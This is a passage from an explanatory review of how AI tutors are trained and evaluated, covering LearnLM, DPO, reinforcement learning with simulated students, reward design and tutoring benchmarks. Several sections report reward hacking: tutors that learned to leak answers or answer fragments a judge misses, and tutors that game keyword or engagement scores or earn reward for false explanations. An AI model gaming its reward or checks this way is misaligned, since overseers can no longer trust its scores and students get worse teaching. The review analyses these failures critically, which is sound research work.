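Sonkar and colleagues addressed this by marking the start and end of each student message during training, so that the model could learn when to imitate a student and when to be accurate. This recovered part of the loss on ARC and somewhat more than half of the loss on TruthfulQA (last row of the table).

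An easier remedy for a developer who only wants a tutor is to leave the student's messages in the conversation but never use them as training targets. Developers who also need a simulated student could train a second model. Sonkar and colleagues argue against this because students' misconceptions contradict each other. Given Ax = B, one student may answer A/B and another B − A. Sonkar and colleagues offer a proof that developers would need many student models, but it assumes that one model can't represent contradictory rules consistently. That assumption is doubtful for a language model, since a prompt can specify which student to play.

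More recent projects focus on the training conversations. Adak and colleagues describe CoDAE, which adds examples to correct tutors that comply too readily, adapt too little or give in to manipulation. ConvoLearn uses long conversations in which students build their own understanding, and it trains a model without updating all of its parameters. With both, the model still learns whatever teaching style the examples contain. A model fine-tuned only on patient questioning won't necessarily respond well when Ms Ahmed asks for a worked example.

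### LearnLM's recipe

Google's first tutoring model, LearnLM-Tutor, had this limitation, and it also received its tutoring lessons after Gemini's ordinary training was over. For the version it released in December 2024, the LearnLM team changed both the examples and the point at which the model saw them. The new recipe had three main parts:

1. **Put an instruction at the start of every example conversation.** Each one describes the particular teaching that follows, so a conversation full of hints opens with a request for hints.
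2. **Collect human preferences in the same form.** Raters see a conversation that begins with a teaching instruction and judge how well the model's replies follow it. Their judgements train the reward model for reinforcement learning.
3. **Mix the teaching data into Gemini's own training.** The team added its data to Gemini's fine-tuning, reward-model and reinforcement-learning stages instead of running separate stages afterwards.

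The instructions have to be specific because a model learns to ignore text that doesn't help it predict the reply. Suppose half of the example tutors give hints and half begin with a worked example, but every conversation opens with "You are a helpful tutor". If nothing else in the conversation indicates the tutor's style, the model can do no better than assign each style a probability of 50%. Its loss for each such choice is then ln 2, or about 0.69, whether or not it uses the instruction. If the conversations open with "Give only hints" or "Begin with a worked example", the model can reduce that loss to nearly zero by using the instruction, so training pushes it to do so.

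Specific instructions also allow tutoring examples to be mixed with other training data. Without them, the data would contain contradictions. In an ordinary example, the response to "Solve 3x + 5 = 20" would be x = 5, while in a tutoring example, the response to the same message would be a question. The model's responses would have to blend the two or vary unpredictably between them. With an instruction in front of the tutoring example, the model can learn both.

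The mixing limits what AI researchers call forgetting. When a developer trains a finished model on tutoring conversations alone, nothing in the data penalises a change that improves the tutoring but weakens the model's coding or factual accuracy. If the data also includes coding and factual questions, such a change raises the loss on those examples, which training then works to reduce. The LearnLM team lists reasoning, factuality, safety and image understanding among the abilities it wanted to protect.

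The team found that SFT improved the model's ability to follow teaching instructions "somewhat", while reinforcement learning was significantly more effective. The team explains that raters' preferences capture subtle differences in how a tutor interprets an instruction over a long conversation. For example, if the instruction is not to reveal the answer, a rater can mark down a reply that stops at 3x = 15. Reinforcement learning also uses replies the model wrote, so it can correct bad habits that never appear in curated examples. But the team's main results compare the finished model with its rivals, so they don't show how much each stage contributed.

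Only a company that controls the model's general training can use this recipe, and Puech and colleagues criticise it as costly and heavily reliant on synthetic data. The LearnLM team argues that other developers shouldn't need to repeat it, because they can write a system instruction for a model that has already learned to follow such instructions. The team considers separate fine-tuning for every application impractical because it costs money, needs maintenance and ties the developer to a base model that will soon be out of date. Vassar and colleagues had this last problem with their fine-tuned GPT-3.5, whose base model they were already calling "then state-of-the-art" when they described the work.

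LearnLM is no longer a separate branch of Google's models. Some of its training data went into Gemini 2.0 in December 2024, and Google now describes LearnLM as "infused" into Gemini, with its improvements available there directly. Developers no longer have to choose between a good tutor and an up-to-date model, but the value of the teaching data is harder to judge. In 2024 the team could compare LearnLM with the Gemini 1.5 Pro model it was based on, and experts on average preferred LearnLM. Now that the teaching data is part of Gemini's ordinary training, outsiders can't compare Gemini with a matching version trained without that data.

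## Training on preferences and rewards

Google was able to improve LearnLM with reinforcement learning because it had raters to compare the model's replies over long conversations. Most other developers of tutors lack such raters and usually get their preference data from language models. Some also let the tutor practise on students simulated by language models. This makes training much cheaper, but the tutor learns whatever those models reward, including their mistakes.

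### Direct Preference Optimization

Much of this work uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies without first building a reward model. It needs two copies of the model. One copy, the reference, stays fixed while training changes the other. To see how training has affected a reply, divide the probability that the changing copy gives it by the probability that the reference gives it, then take the natural logarithm. If this log-ratio is positive, training has made the reply more likely. The quantity that training reduces is

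loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of preferred reply − log-ratio of rejected reply))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how close the model must stay to the reference, and a smaller β lets it move further away.

Suppose a student asks for help with 3x + 5 = 20. The preferred reply is "What could you do to both sides to get rid of the 5?" and the rejected one is "x is 5". Before training, the two copies of the model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training raises the preferred reply's log-ratio to +2 and lowers the rejected reply's to −3, the model has become about 7 times as likely to ask the question and about one-twentieth as likely to give the answer. With β = 0.1, the scaled gap is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. The sigmoid of 0.5 is about 0.62, so the loss is about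 0.47. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the loss would be about 0.97.

Because of the logarithm and sigmoid, widening the gap reduces the loss by less as the gap grows. At a gap of 0.5, a small further increase reduces the loss by about 0.38 times that increase, but at a gap of 5 it reduces the loss by less than 0.01 times the increase. The equation printed by Sonkar and colleagues omits both functions, so training on it as written would reward the model equally for each increase, however large the gap already was. They trained with a standard software library, so the error probably didn't affect their results.

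The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 give the same loss of 0.47, even though the model has become less likely to ask the good question. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the tutor writes the preferred reply, so a developer still has to read its output.

### Building the pairs

Sonkar and colleagues tested preference learning on biology conversations generated with their earlier CLASS method, with GPT-4 playing both student and tutor. Each tutor message had three labels: the tutor's judgement of the student's latest reply, the action the tutor chose, and progress on the current part of the problem.

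The researchers fine-tuned several open-weight models on 600 of these conversations. They then had a fine-tuned tutor and the GPT-4 tutor reply to the same student messages. Whenever any of their labels differed, GPT-4's reply became the preferred one and the fine-tuned tutor's became the rejected one. For example, if GPT-4 gave a hint and the fine-tuned tutor gave the solution, the pair would train the model to hint.

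After DPO, accuracy on the three labels rose from 64% to 77% for Llama and from 65% to 74% for Mistral. A third model, Zephyr, went from 23% to 73%, but its low starting point suggests that its fine-tuning had failed. DPO also seemed to reduce drift. The fine-tuned Llama fell from 75% to 60% by the eighth round of a conversation, while the DPO version stayed at about 75%.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with GPT-4's labels. If GPT-4 misjudged a student's answer, a model that made the same mistake was marked correct. The measure also leaves out the message the student would read, so a tutor could be marked correct for labelling its action a hint even if it then wrote out the solution. No students took part, so the results can't show whether anyone would learn more.

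The comparison was also uneven. The models trained with DPO had seen a second set of 600 conversations that the fine-tuned models had not, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra data. A fairer comparison would have used models fine-tuned on all 1,200 conversations.

The paper's perplexity measurements also suggest that most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, before DPO. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and for a good tutor it should be lower for hints than for premature solutions. The original Llama's perplexities were nearly equal, at 2.02 for hints after a wrong answer and 2.04 for solutions. Fine-tuning changed these to 1.77 and 2.44, and DPO then changed them only to 1.70 and 2.45.

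Petukhova and colleagues, whose small maths tutor was competitive with GPT-5, built their preference pairs more deliberately. GPT-5 wrote a good reply to a student's mistake, and GPT-4.1 then wrote a worse version with one specific flaw: making a false statement, missing the mistake, addressing the wrong misconception, revealing the final answer or using confusing wording. This produced 29,390 pairs.

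A model trained this way learns the contrasts in its pairs, so those contrasts have to be right. When the researchers read their pairs, they found that many of the supposedly confusing replies were just paraphrases, no worse than the originals, so they gave those pairs half the usual weight. They also noticed that the trained tutor often copied a wrong number from the problem or the student's work. They added 20,000 pairs in which the rejected reply had altered numbers, and the share of factually correct replies rose from 60% to 70%.

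DPO didn't always help, however. GPT-4.1-nano's factual accuracy fell from 84% after fine-tuning to 67% after DPO. When people compared the best small tutor with its version before DPO, they preferred the DPO version only 35% of the time, with ties allowed.

### Rewarding the student's next answer

In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs that favored tutor replies likely to lead to a correct answer in the student's next message. They estimated that likelihood with a form of knowledge tracing that works from the text of a conversation.

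They collected possible tutor replies from human tutors, GPT-4o and two small Llama models, and gave each a score:

score = λ × (predicted chance of a correct next answer) + (1 − λ) × (GPT-4o's rating of the teaching)

They weighted the two parts equally (λ = 0.5) and formed a pair only when the scores differed by more than 0.1. This produced 9,662 training pairs. They then used DPO to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had already learned to imitate GPT-4o's tutoring.

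The average predicted chance of a correct next answer was 0.65 with the new tutor, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. GPT-4o rated the new tutor's teaching at 9.37 out of 10 and its own at 9.40.

One of their examples shows how the tutor did this. In a maths problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen, and a student has forgotten to subtract what she paid. GPT-4o's reply worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked the student to recalculate the total. The trained tutor asked, "If $50 is for 12, how much is $50 divided by 2?" The predicted chance of a correct answer was 0.59 after GPT-4o's reply and 0.84 after the trained tutor's. Both replies got 10 out of 10 for teaching, so their combined scores would be about 0.80 and 0.92. That difference comes entirely from the predicted chance of a correct answer, and it is large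 enough for the two replies to form a pair.

The smaller question is arguably better here, since GPT-4o had done half the problem for the student. But the same score would also favour questions that are too easy. A student who divides 50 by 2 has practised division, but the hard part was deciding what to subtract from what. If a tutor breaks every problem into steps this small, the student may answer every question correctly and still be unable to plan a solution alone. Scarlatos and colleagues included the teaching rating partly to discourage oversimplification, and they report that the tutor's questions were usually more demanding than simple arithmetic.

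The predictor was fairly good at telling right answers from wrong ones on MathDial, but GPT-3.5 had played MathDial's students, so the tutor was learning to help a language model answer its next question. Two university students also judged 50 sets of replies and on average favoured the trained tutor. However, they hardly agreed about which reply would lead to a correct answer (a rank correlation of 0.06, where 0 means no relationship), so their judgments are very weak support for the prediction. Scarlatos and colleagues call the lack of real students their most significant limitation.

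### Rewarding whole conversations

A tutor that considers only its next answer may never learn to let a student struggle for a few minutes. Reinforcement learning can instead reward the tutor once, at the end of a conversation. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train TutorRL from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The tutor practised on students played by Llama 3.1 (8B).

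For each maths problem, the tutor held eight conversations with the simulated student. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compared each conversation's reward with the average of the eight. It made the tutor's messages more likely if the conversation scored above average and less likely if it scored below. As with LearnLM, the tutor learned from its own replies, whereas DPO usually trains on a fixed set of replies.

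The reward had two parts. After the conversation, the student model tried the problem several times, and the tutor earned the proportion of correct attempts. Another language model then judged the conversation, checking whether the tutor had leaked the answer and whether it had been helpful. If any of these judgements was negative, the tutor lost a penalty, λ:

reward = share of correct attempts − λ × (1 if any judgement is negative, otherwise 0)

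This λ is different from the weight in the previous formula. The next table shows how its size affected the finished tutor on 500 new problems. "Gain" is the percentage-point increase in the student's success rate from before the conversation to after it.

| Tutor | Gain | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
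| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Trained with λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give the answer away in nearly nine out of ten conversations. Larger penalties generally reduced both leakage and the student's success, but not consistently. The tutor trained with λ = 1.25 leaked less than the one trained with λ = 1, and its student succeeded more, so some of the smaller differences are probably noise. In this simulation, most of the trained tutors beat the original model on both measures.

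The gains are difficult to interpret because the student model still had the conversation in its context when it tried the problem again. If the tutor had written the answer, the student only had to copy it. Even if the tutor hadn't, the test used the same problem, so it didn't measure transfer to new problems. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM's gain may be small because it gives direct help too rarely. The gain might also be small because LearnLM is better suited to people than to a small Llama model.

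Reinforcement learning reduced the tutor's own mathematical ability less than imitation did. On a standard set of 500 competition problems, the original model scored 75.4%. A version fine-tuned on tutoring conversations that the judge had accepted scored 66.0%, while one trained with a strict form of the reward scored 73.6%. But the reward had no separate term for factual accuracy, so a tutor could make a false statement and still receive the full reward if the student model got the right answer anyway and the judge didn't object. When Petukhova and colleagues tested TutorRL on different problems, GPT-5 judged only 39.8% of its replies factually correct.

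The penalty also works only if the judge catches leaks. Suppose a student succeeds 50% of the time after honest tutoring and 90% of the time after a leak, so leaking raises the first part of the reward by 0.4. Let q be the chance that the judge notices. Leaking pays whenever

0.4 > λ × q

With λ = 0.75 and a perfect judge, the average penalty for a leak is 0.75, which is more than the model gains by leaking. If the judge notices only half of all leaks, the average penalty falls to 0.375, which is less than the gain. Training will then favour the kinds of leak that the judge misses, which further lowers q, the share of leaks it notices. AI researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model earns a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, even if it has no intention to cheat.

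Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that tutors trained with low penalties used fragments of the answer, such as "2+3=?". A judge that checked only for the final answer could miss these hints, just as it could miss a tutor writing 3x = 15 and asking for x. To check that the tutor hadn't merely learned the weaknesses of its training judge, the researchers measured leakage with a model from a different company. This precaution is sensible, but two language models may well miss the same leak.

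TutorRL's training also treated all of the tutor's messages in a conversation the same, so a poor hint was rewarded as much as a good one if the student eventually succeeded. Adak and colleagues write that scores for each message are generally easier to train on but easier to game, while later rewards reflect student learning more closely but are noisier and depend more on the simulated student.

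### Adding more teaching goals

Some researchers have tried to reward tutors for more than avoiding leaks. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to score each conversation on eight dimensions: accuracy, leakage, completeness, mental load, guiding questions, help with reflecting on one's own thinking, adaptation to the student, and emotional support. A tutor that never finished helping with the problem got zero on all eight, so it couldn't earn points by asking pleasant questions that led nowhere.

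PEARL subtracts each dimension's average from its score and divides by the spread in that dimension before combining the eight scores. A plain average would let the most variable score dominate. Suppose that across several conversations about a problem, the leakage score ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 while emotional support ranges only from 0.7 to 0.9. Differences between the conversations' averages would then come almost entirely from leakage. However, PEARL's method can make a modest difference in emotional support count as much as a large difference in leakage. Rounding each score to one of five levels reduces this problem by removing trivial differences.

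Reinforcement learning with this reward also unexpectedly lengthened the tutor's conversations, from an average of 6.8 rounds to 16.7, while the judge's overall score rose from 81.5 to 88.6. A longer conversation gives the tutor more opportunities to ask reflective questions and offer encouragement, and a simulated student doesn't get bored or run out of time.

Chang and colleagues responded with a penalty for taking more turns than the shortest completed conversation about the same problem. The penalty can lower a score only to the bottom of its level, so a long but much better conversation still scores higher than a short, mediocre one. The average length fell from 15.0 rounds to 6.9 and the overall score rose slightly, from 92.1 to 92.9, but the score for guiding questions fell from 93.3 to 88.6.

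Those figures come from the same reward model that trained the tutor, so they could be inflated. But an outside judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, also found a large improvement, from 69.1 for the original model to 84.2 for PEARL. The score for avoiding leaks rose from 41.1 to 76.5. Experienced teachers compared complete conversations without knowing which model had produced them. They preferred PEARL to the original mid-sized open-weight model about two-thirds of the time (counting a tie as half). But they preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, two ordinary commercial models with a tutoring prompt, to PEARL, despite its specialised training.

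Judging a conversation on eight dimensions takes a capable model. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, tried a simpler reward on a tutor for Chinese primary-school science. The tutor earned points when its reply demanded more advanced thinking than the child's question, and also for signs of engagement, such as analogies and rhetorical questions. It could lose points for using key terms that the child hadn't mentioned, which might include "photosynthesis" if the child asked why plants need sunlight.

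They tested the tutor in four-round conversations with a simulated child. A conversation counted as a success if the child expressed the main idea and the tutor never used a key term. The overall score was

score = success rate − 0.5 × leak rate

Two hypothetical tutors each have 100 conversations. Tutor A succeeds in 55 and leaks a key term in 35, so its score is 0.55 − 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.375. Tutor B succeeds in 45 and leaks in 5, so its score is 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425. Tutor B scores higher, although 50 of its students neither expressed the idea nor heard the term, compared with 10 of Tutor A's. Under this score, a leak is worse than leaving a child stuck. That ranking may be reasonable after one round, but many teachers would disagree with it after four failed attempts.

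Surprisingly, the penalty for key terms seemed to backfire. The tutor succeeded on 13 of 30 questions (43.3%) and leaked on 7 (23.3%) with the penalty, compared with 19 successes (63.3%) and 4 leaks (13.3%) without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged scientific vocabulary in general, including words that would have made useful hints. This is possible, but with so few questions, the differences could easily be due to chance.

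A tutor could also easily game both parts of the leak rule. It could explain that "plants use light to make their own sugar" without writing "photosynthesis" and still pass a keyword check. It could earn engagement points by opening every reply with "Imagine…" or "Have you ever noticed…?", even if the question didn't advance the lesson.

### How simulated students differ from real ones

All of these conversation-level rewards depend on a simulated student. The simplest way to build one is to tell a language model to behave like a student, perhaps with a description of the student's personality or gaps in knowledge. More elaborate systems use several models. *How Real Is AI Tutoring?* (2025) describes one with three roles, in which a teacher asks questions, a student answers according to assigned knowledge gaps, and a "dean" monitors the conversation's quality and decides whose turn it is.

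PEARL's simulator keeps some of the student's characteristics outside the text. It breaks each problem into pieces of knowledge, records which ones the student has mastered and updates the record during the conversation. It also gives the student five traits, including attention and perseverance. A model first chooses the student's next action, such as trying a step, asking for help or going off topic, and then a model writes a matching message.

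Another approach is to train the simulator on real students' messages. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared this with prompting, using about 1,900 online conversations between human tutors and students on Eedi. At each student turn, they had a model write the next message and compared it with the real one. The table shows how often the two messages were of the same type, such as an answer or a request for information. The last column shows how often the simulated student made the same mistake when the real message contained one.

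| How the researchers built the student | Same type of message | Same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with simple instructions | 50% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 with a personality profile | 53% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 with a similar conversation as an example | 51% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 with a summary of this student's behaviour in the same conversation | 51% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) fine-tuned on real students' messages | 67% | 7% |
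| The same Llama after DPO | 68% | 5% |

The models prompted to play students were right too often. Even with a summary of what the real student had done, GPT-4.1 reproduced fewer than one in five of the mistakes. Its messages were also too long and too well written. They averaged almost 11 words when it had an example conversation, while real students' messages averaged about 4. When a tutor asked whether a pupil was happy to enter an answer, the pupil wrote "yes", but one prompted model wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D."

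Fine-tuning simulated students on real students' messages made their style and behaviour much more realistic, but their messages were too short and their mistakes hardly improved in realism. The models also wrote in much the same way whichever student they were simulating, whereas some real students were talkative, some barely replied and some sounded helpless throughout. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because a real student might answer differently on another day. But a tutor that practises on these simulated students will rarely meet the persistent, specific mistakes it most needs to learn to handle.

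Checks on the other simulators are less demanding. Wang and colleagues compared each simulated child's message with the closest real message about the same question. The average similarity was 0.449, where 1 would mean the same meaning, which shows that the simulated child was usually on topic. For PEARL, human experts correctly distinguished simulated messages from real ones 61.8% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. That is a fairly good result, but a message can look real without showing how a real student would react to a bad explanation.

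### The StudentSim chess tutor

A simulated student used for training has to sound like a student and respond sensibly to teaching. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), a Microsoft-led project, measured these abilities separately. Fidelity is how well the simulator matches a particular student's own answers, and responsiveness is how often it reaches the right answer after reading a tutor's guidance.

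Each student leaves too few records to train a model from scratch. The researchers therefore trained a small model on many students' records, then adapted it to simulate each of 60 individual chess players, English learners and maths students. In chess, the simulators predicted the player's actual move 51.5% of the time, while GPT-5.4, when told about the player, did so 23.2% of the time. In maths, the simulators' lead in fidelity was much smaller, at 63.8% to 61.2%.

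After guidance, the simulated chess players found the right move 90.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for GPT-5.4. Yang and colleagues treat a higher figure as better, which is questionable. In chess and maths, a language model wrote the guidance, and the simulator's target was the correct answer, not what a real student did after reading it. Real students misread hints, ignore them and repeat their mistakes. A simulator that gets nearly everything right after one hint might be less realistic, and training with it would do little to teach a tutor what to do when a hint fails.

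The researchers then used their simulator to train a chess tutor. The tutor read a position in which a real player had made a bad move and gave advice. The simulated player chose another move, and a chess engine measured how much better it was. The tutor's reward was based on this improvement. For comparison, the researchers trained the same starting model with GPT-5.4 as the simulated player. Eight competitive chess players rated the results.

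| Chess tutor | Replies without a misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Reward from the GPT-5.4 simulator | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Reward using StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Training with GPT-5.4 as the student left the tutor less accurate (71.6%) than it was without reinforcement learning (75.7%). The move-quality reward would explain such a drop. If the tutor recommends a strong queen move but gives a false reason for it, the simulated player can still make the move, and the tutor earns the full reward. A human player would remember the false reason. The drop is uncertain, though, because the averages rest on 74 ratings and the difference amounts to about three of them.

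StudentSim's lead in accuracy is much larger, but the simulator may not be the reason. Its reward included two scores that the GPT-5.4 version lacked. One penalised advice that misdescribed the board, and the other measured whether the advice followed the intended teaching style. These correspond closely to the two columns where StudentSim did best. Yang and colleagues argue that the extra scores were possible only because they could read their own simulator's internal workings, which a closed model such as GPT-5.4 doesn't allow. Even so, a fair test of the simulators would use only the move-quality reward for both. On quality of guidance, which neither extra score targets so directly, StudentSim's lead was only 0.23 points.

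The same weakness could affect a maths tutor. Suppose a tutor says to begin 3x + 5 = 20 by dividing only the 3x and the 20 by 3. This is wrong, because the 5 has to be divided too. A simulated student that already knows algebra might ignore the advice, subtract 5 and answer correctly. Training would then reward the tutor for a false explanation. *MisconceptDialogue* provides some evidence of this problem, as its simulated students did about as well when their tutors had a deliberately wrong diagnosis.

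Testing a tutor on unfamiliar simulators can show whether it has learned only the habits of one. PEARL passed this test, improving on its original model by 11 to 15 points with each of three simulators. But all three were language models, and they may share an unrealistic ability to recover from bad teaching. Scarlatos and colleagues recommend thorough trials with real students before anyone deploys such a tutor widely. A developer could also run a cheaper check before training by giving the simulated student false hints. If the simulated student improves as much with false hints as with good ones, its success shouldn't be used as a reward.

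## Rubrics and benchmarks for teaching quality

Anyone who prompts or trains an AI tutor needs to know whether doing so improved its teaching. Trials with students take months, so most researchers score the tutor's replies against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. A rubric and a fixed set of student messages together make a benchmark, which different teams can run on different models.

For years most teams wrote their own rubrics, which made their results hard to compare. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) merged four earlier rubrics into one that covers only replies to students who have made a mistake or become confused in maths.

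They began with four principles: students should take an active part, and the tutor should adapt to them, avoid overloading them and keep them motivated. They turned these into eight questions that a reader can answer about a single reply. Each question has three possible labels, such as "yes", "to some extent" and "no", one of which is desired. Four annotators then trained on examples, took a quiz and separately labelled the same eight conversations, to check that they understood the questions in the same way.

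The resulting benchmark, MRBench, has 192 conversations that stop after the student's mistake. Sixty come from Bridge, a collection of real online lessons with primary-school children, and the other 132 come from MathDial, where the students are simulated. Seven language models each wrote the tutor's next message, limited to one sentence. Together with the human tutors' replies, this made 1,596 responses.

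### Scoring a single reply

Suppose a student working on 3x + 5 = 20 writes "I got 3x = 25", and the tutor answers, "Good start! Have another look at what you did with the 5." The table gives this invented reply's scores on MRBench's eight dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Desired label | This reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | Does the tutor recognise the mistake? | Yes | Yes |
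| Mistake location | Does the reply point to where the mistake is? | Yes | Yes |
| Revealing of the answer | Does it give the final answer, right or wrong? | No | No |
| Providing guidance | Does it offer correct and relevant help? | Yes | To some extent |
| Actionability | Is it clear what the student should do next? | Yes | Yes |
| Coherence | Does it fit what the student has said? | Yes | Yes |
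| Tutor tone | Is it encouraging, neutral or offensive? | Encouraging | Encouraging |
| Human-likeness | Does it sound natural? | Yes | Yes |

The reply gets seven of the eight desired labels. It misses one because the hint is correct but lacks detail. A stricter reader might also mark it down for location, since it doesn't say what was wrong with the step.

Suppose the tutor had written, "Good start, but it should be 3x = 15. What is x?" This reply would probably get all eight desired labels. MRBench counts a reply as revealing the answer only if it gives the final answer, so a tutor can do the step the lesson was about for the student and still earn a perfect score.

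Maurya and colleagues report how often each tutor received the desired label. The table shows four of the dimensions.

| Tutor | Identified the mistake | Kept the answer back | Gave guidance | Made the next step clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert humans | 76% | 91% | 67% | 76% |
| Novice humans (Bridge only) | 43% | 80% | 12% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 53% | 76% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 94% | 81% | 77% | 74% |
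| Phi-3 | 29% | 74% | 18% | 12% |

GPT-4 nearly always identified the student's mistake but gave away the answer almost half the time. It withheld the answer only 26% of the time in the Bridge conversations, compared with 66% in MathDial. Many Bridge problems take a single step, so it is hard to give a hint without revealing the answer.

The expert humans' lower score for identifying mistakes may partly reflect the rubric. A tutor who asks "How did you get 25?" is trying to find out what the student was thinking, but hasn't said that anything is wrong. SafeTutors treats judging an answer before the student has had a chance to as a possible harm, so pointing out mistakes immediately could raise a tutor's score on this rubric and lower it on SafeTutors.

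The paper's main table lists an encouraging tone in 92% of the expert humans' replies. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the figures for the two sets of conversations are 14% and 11%, which average 12%. If 12% is right, the experts were encouraging less often than any of the seven models. None of the tutors was offensive, so nearly all of the experts' other replies must have been neutral.

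### Expert reviews of whole conversations

A single reply can't show whether a tutor keeps a student on track or notices that its hints aren't working. To evaluate its 2024 model, Google's team therefore asked experts to review whole conversations, as *LearnLM* describes in detail.

The team wrote 49 scenarios, each specifying a subject, a learning goal, a type of student, an opening message and a system instruction for the tutor. In one, a bored teenager has to discuss Yorick's skull in *Hamlet* the next day, wants a quick explanation and keeps changing the subject. Experienced tutors played the students. Each acted out a scenario twice, once with LearnLM and once with another model, without knowing which was which. Each conversation had to last at least ten messages.

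A separate group of experts then read the transcripts and rated each tutor on 29 statements, using a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Two of the statements were that the tutor doesn't give away answers too quickly and that it doesn't withhold information unproductively, so a tutor that refused to help should lose marks. The experts could mark a statement as not applicable if they explained why. Finally, they compared the two tutors directly.

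The team collected 2,360 conversations and 10,192 expert assessments, with an average of three experts reviewing each pair of conversations. The paper's overview reports 186 role-players and 248 reviewers, but its detailed description reports 168 and 228.

The reviewers preferred LearnLM to all three rivals, with an average preference strength of +31% over GPT-4o, +11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and +13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro, LearnLM's base model. These percentages measure how strongly reviewers leaned towards LearnLM, not how many of them chose it. Probably 0 means no overall preference and +100% means that everyone thought LearnLM "much better". The lead over GPT-4o would then be nearly one step on the seven-point scale, roughly the difference between "about the same" and "slightly better", and the lead over Claude would be a third of a step. All four models date from 2024, so the result is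 weak evidence of which company has the best tutor now.

The people who had played the students were less impressed with LearnLM. They preferred it to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the 203 written explanations that the team coded, those who preferred LearnLM were more likely to mention that it stayed on topic, challenged them or held back answers. Those who preferred another model more often mentioned clarity, conversational style or the amount of information. One complained that LearnLM was "too reticent to help by giving answers" when the student plainly needed it.

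A smaller study in medicine had a similar outcome. Eighteen medical students played the learners, and nine physicians who teach reviewed the conversations. The physicians consistently favoured LearnLM over Gemini 1.5 Pro. The students had no decisive preference, though they leaned towards finding LearnLM more enjoyable.

The LearnLM Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, repeated the exercise with newer models. In the study, 189 educators played students in 1,333 blind match-ups, each between two models, and 206 experts made 4,306 assessments of the transcripts. When the experts named a better tutor, they chose Gemini 2.5 Pro 82% of the time against GPT-4o, 74% against OpenAI's o3, 71% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 61% against ChatGPT-4o, the version of GPT-4o then running in the ChatGPT app.

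These win rates leave out ties, which makes the differences look larger. If experts had called 30% of the match-ups with ChatGPT-4o a tie, for example, Gemini would have won 43% of all the match-ups and lost 27%. The team also converted wins into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A 61% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of about 78 points, and an 82% chance to a gap of about 260.

Role-players and reviewers disagreed again. When asked which conversation had better helped them reach their learning goal, the role-players ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equal first. The reviewers read the same conversations and put Gemini clearly ahead. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was a bad tutor. The team explains the disagreement by saying that what students find helpful at the time often isn't good teaching. That may be right,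 but neither group measured learning. The reviewers may also have underestimated how tiresome the questioning was, since they only read it.

Google wrote the scenarios and the rubric, recruited the experts and trained the model that won both times. Blind comparison prevents experts from favouring a brand, but it doesn't stop a company from testing the qualities it has worked hardest on. An outside team could reduce this worry fairly cheaply by running the same models on its own scenarios.

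### Automatic scores

Expert reviews are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that developers can run without human raters. Its seven tasks test whether a model can solve problems, understand students' mistakes and write good replies.

Only the replies have no answer key, so the researchers trained a small reward model to score them. They gave it pairs of replies to the same student and adjusted it to reduce

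loss = −log σ(score of better reply − score of worse reply − m)

Here σ is the sigmoid function from the DPO formula. The margin m can be set to require a wider gap between the scores when one reply is much better. If the better reply scores 2 and the worse one 1, the loss is about 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. The better reply in a pair might include a guiding question or have more of MRBench's desired labels, while the worse one might contain part of the solution.

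The researchers tested the reward model on 482 pairs from Bridge, in which an expert teacher had rewritten a novice's reply. It scored the expert's version higher 84% of the time. General-purpose language models used as judges did so less than 70% of the time, even with detailed teaching guidelines. Two reward models that do well at rating ordinary chat were only slightly better than chance, which supports the view that good chat replies and good teaching replies differ. However, the experts' replies in MRBench's Bridge conversations averaged 75 characters and the novices' 45, so a rule that always picked the longer reply might also have done well.

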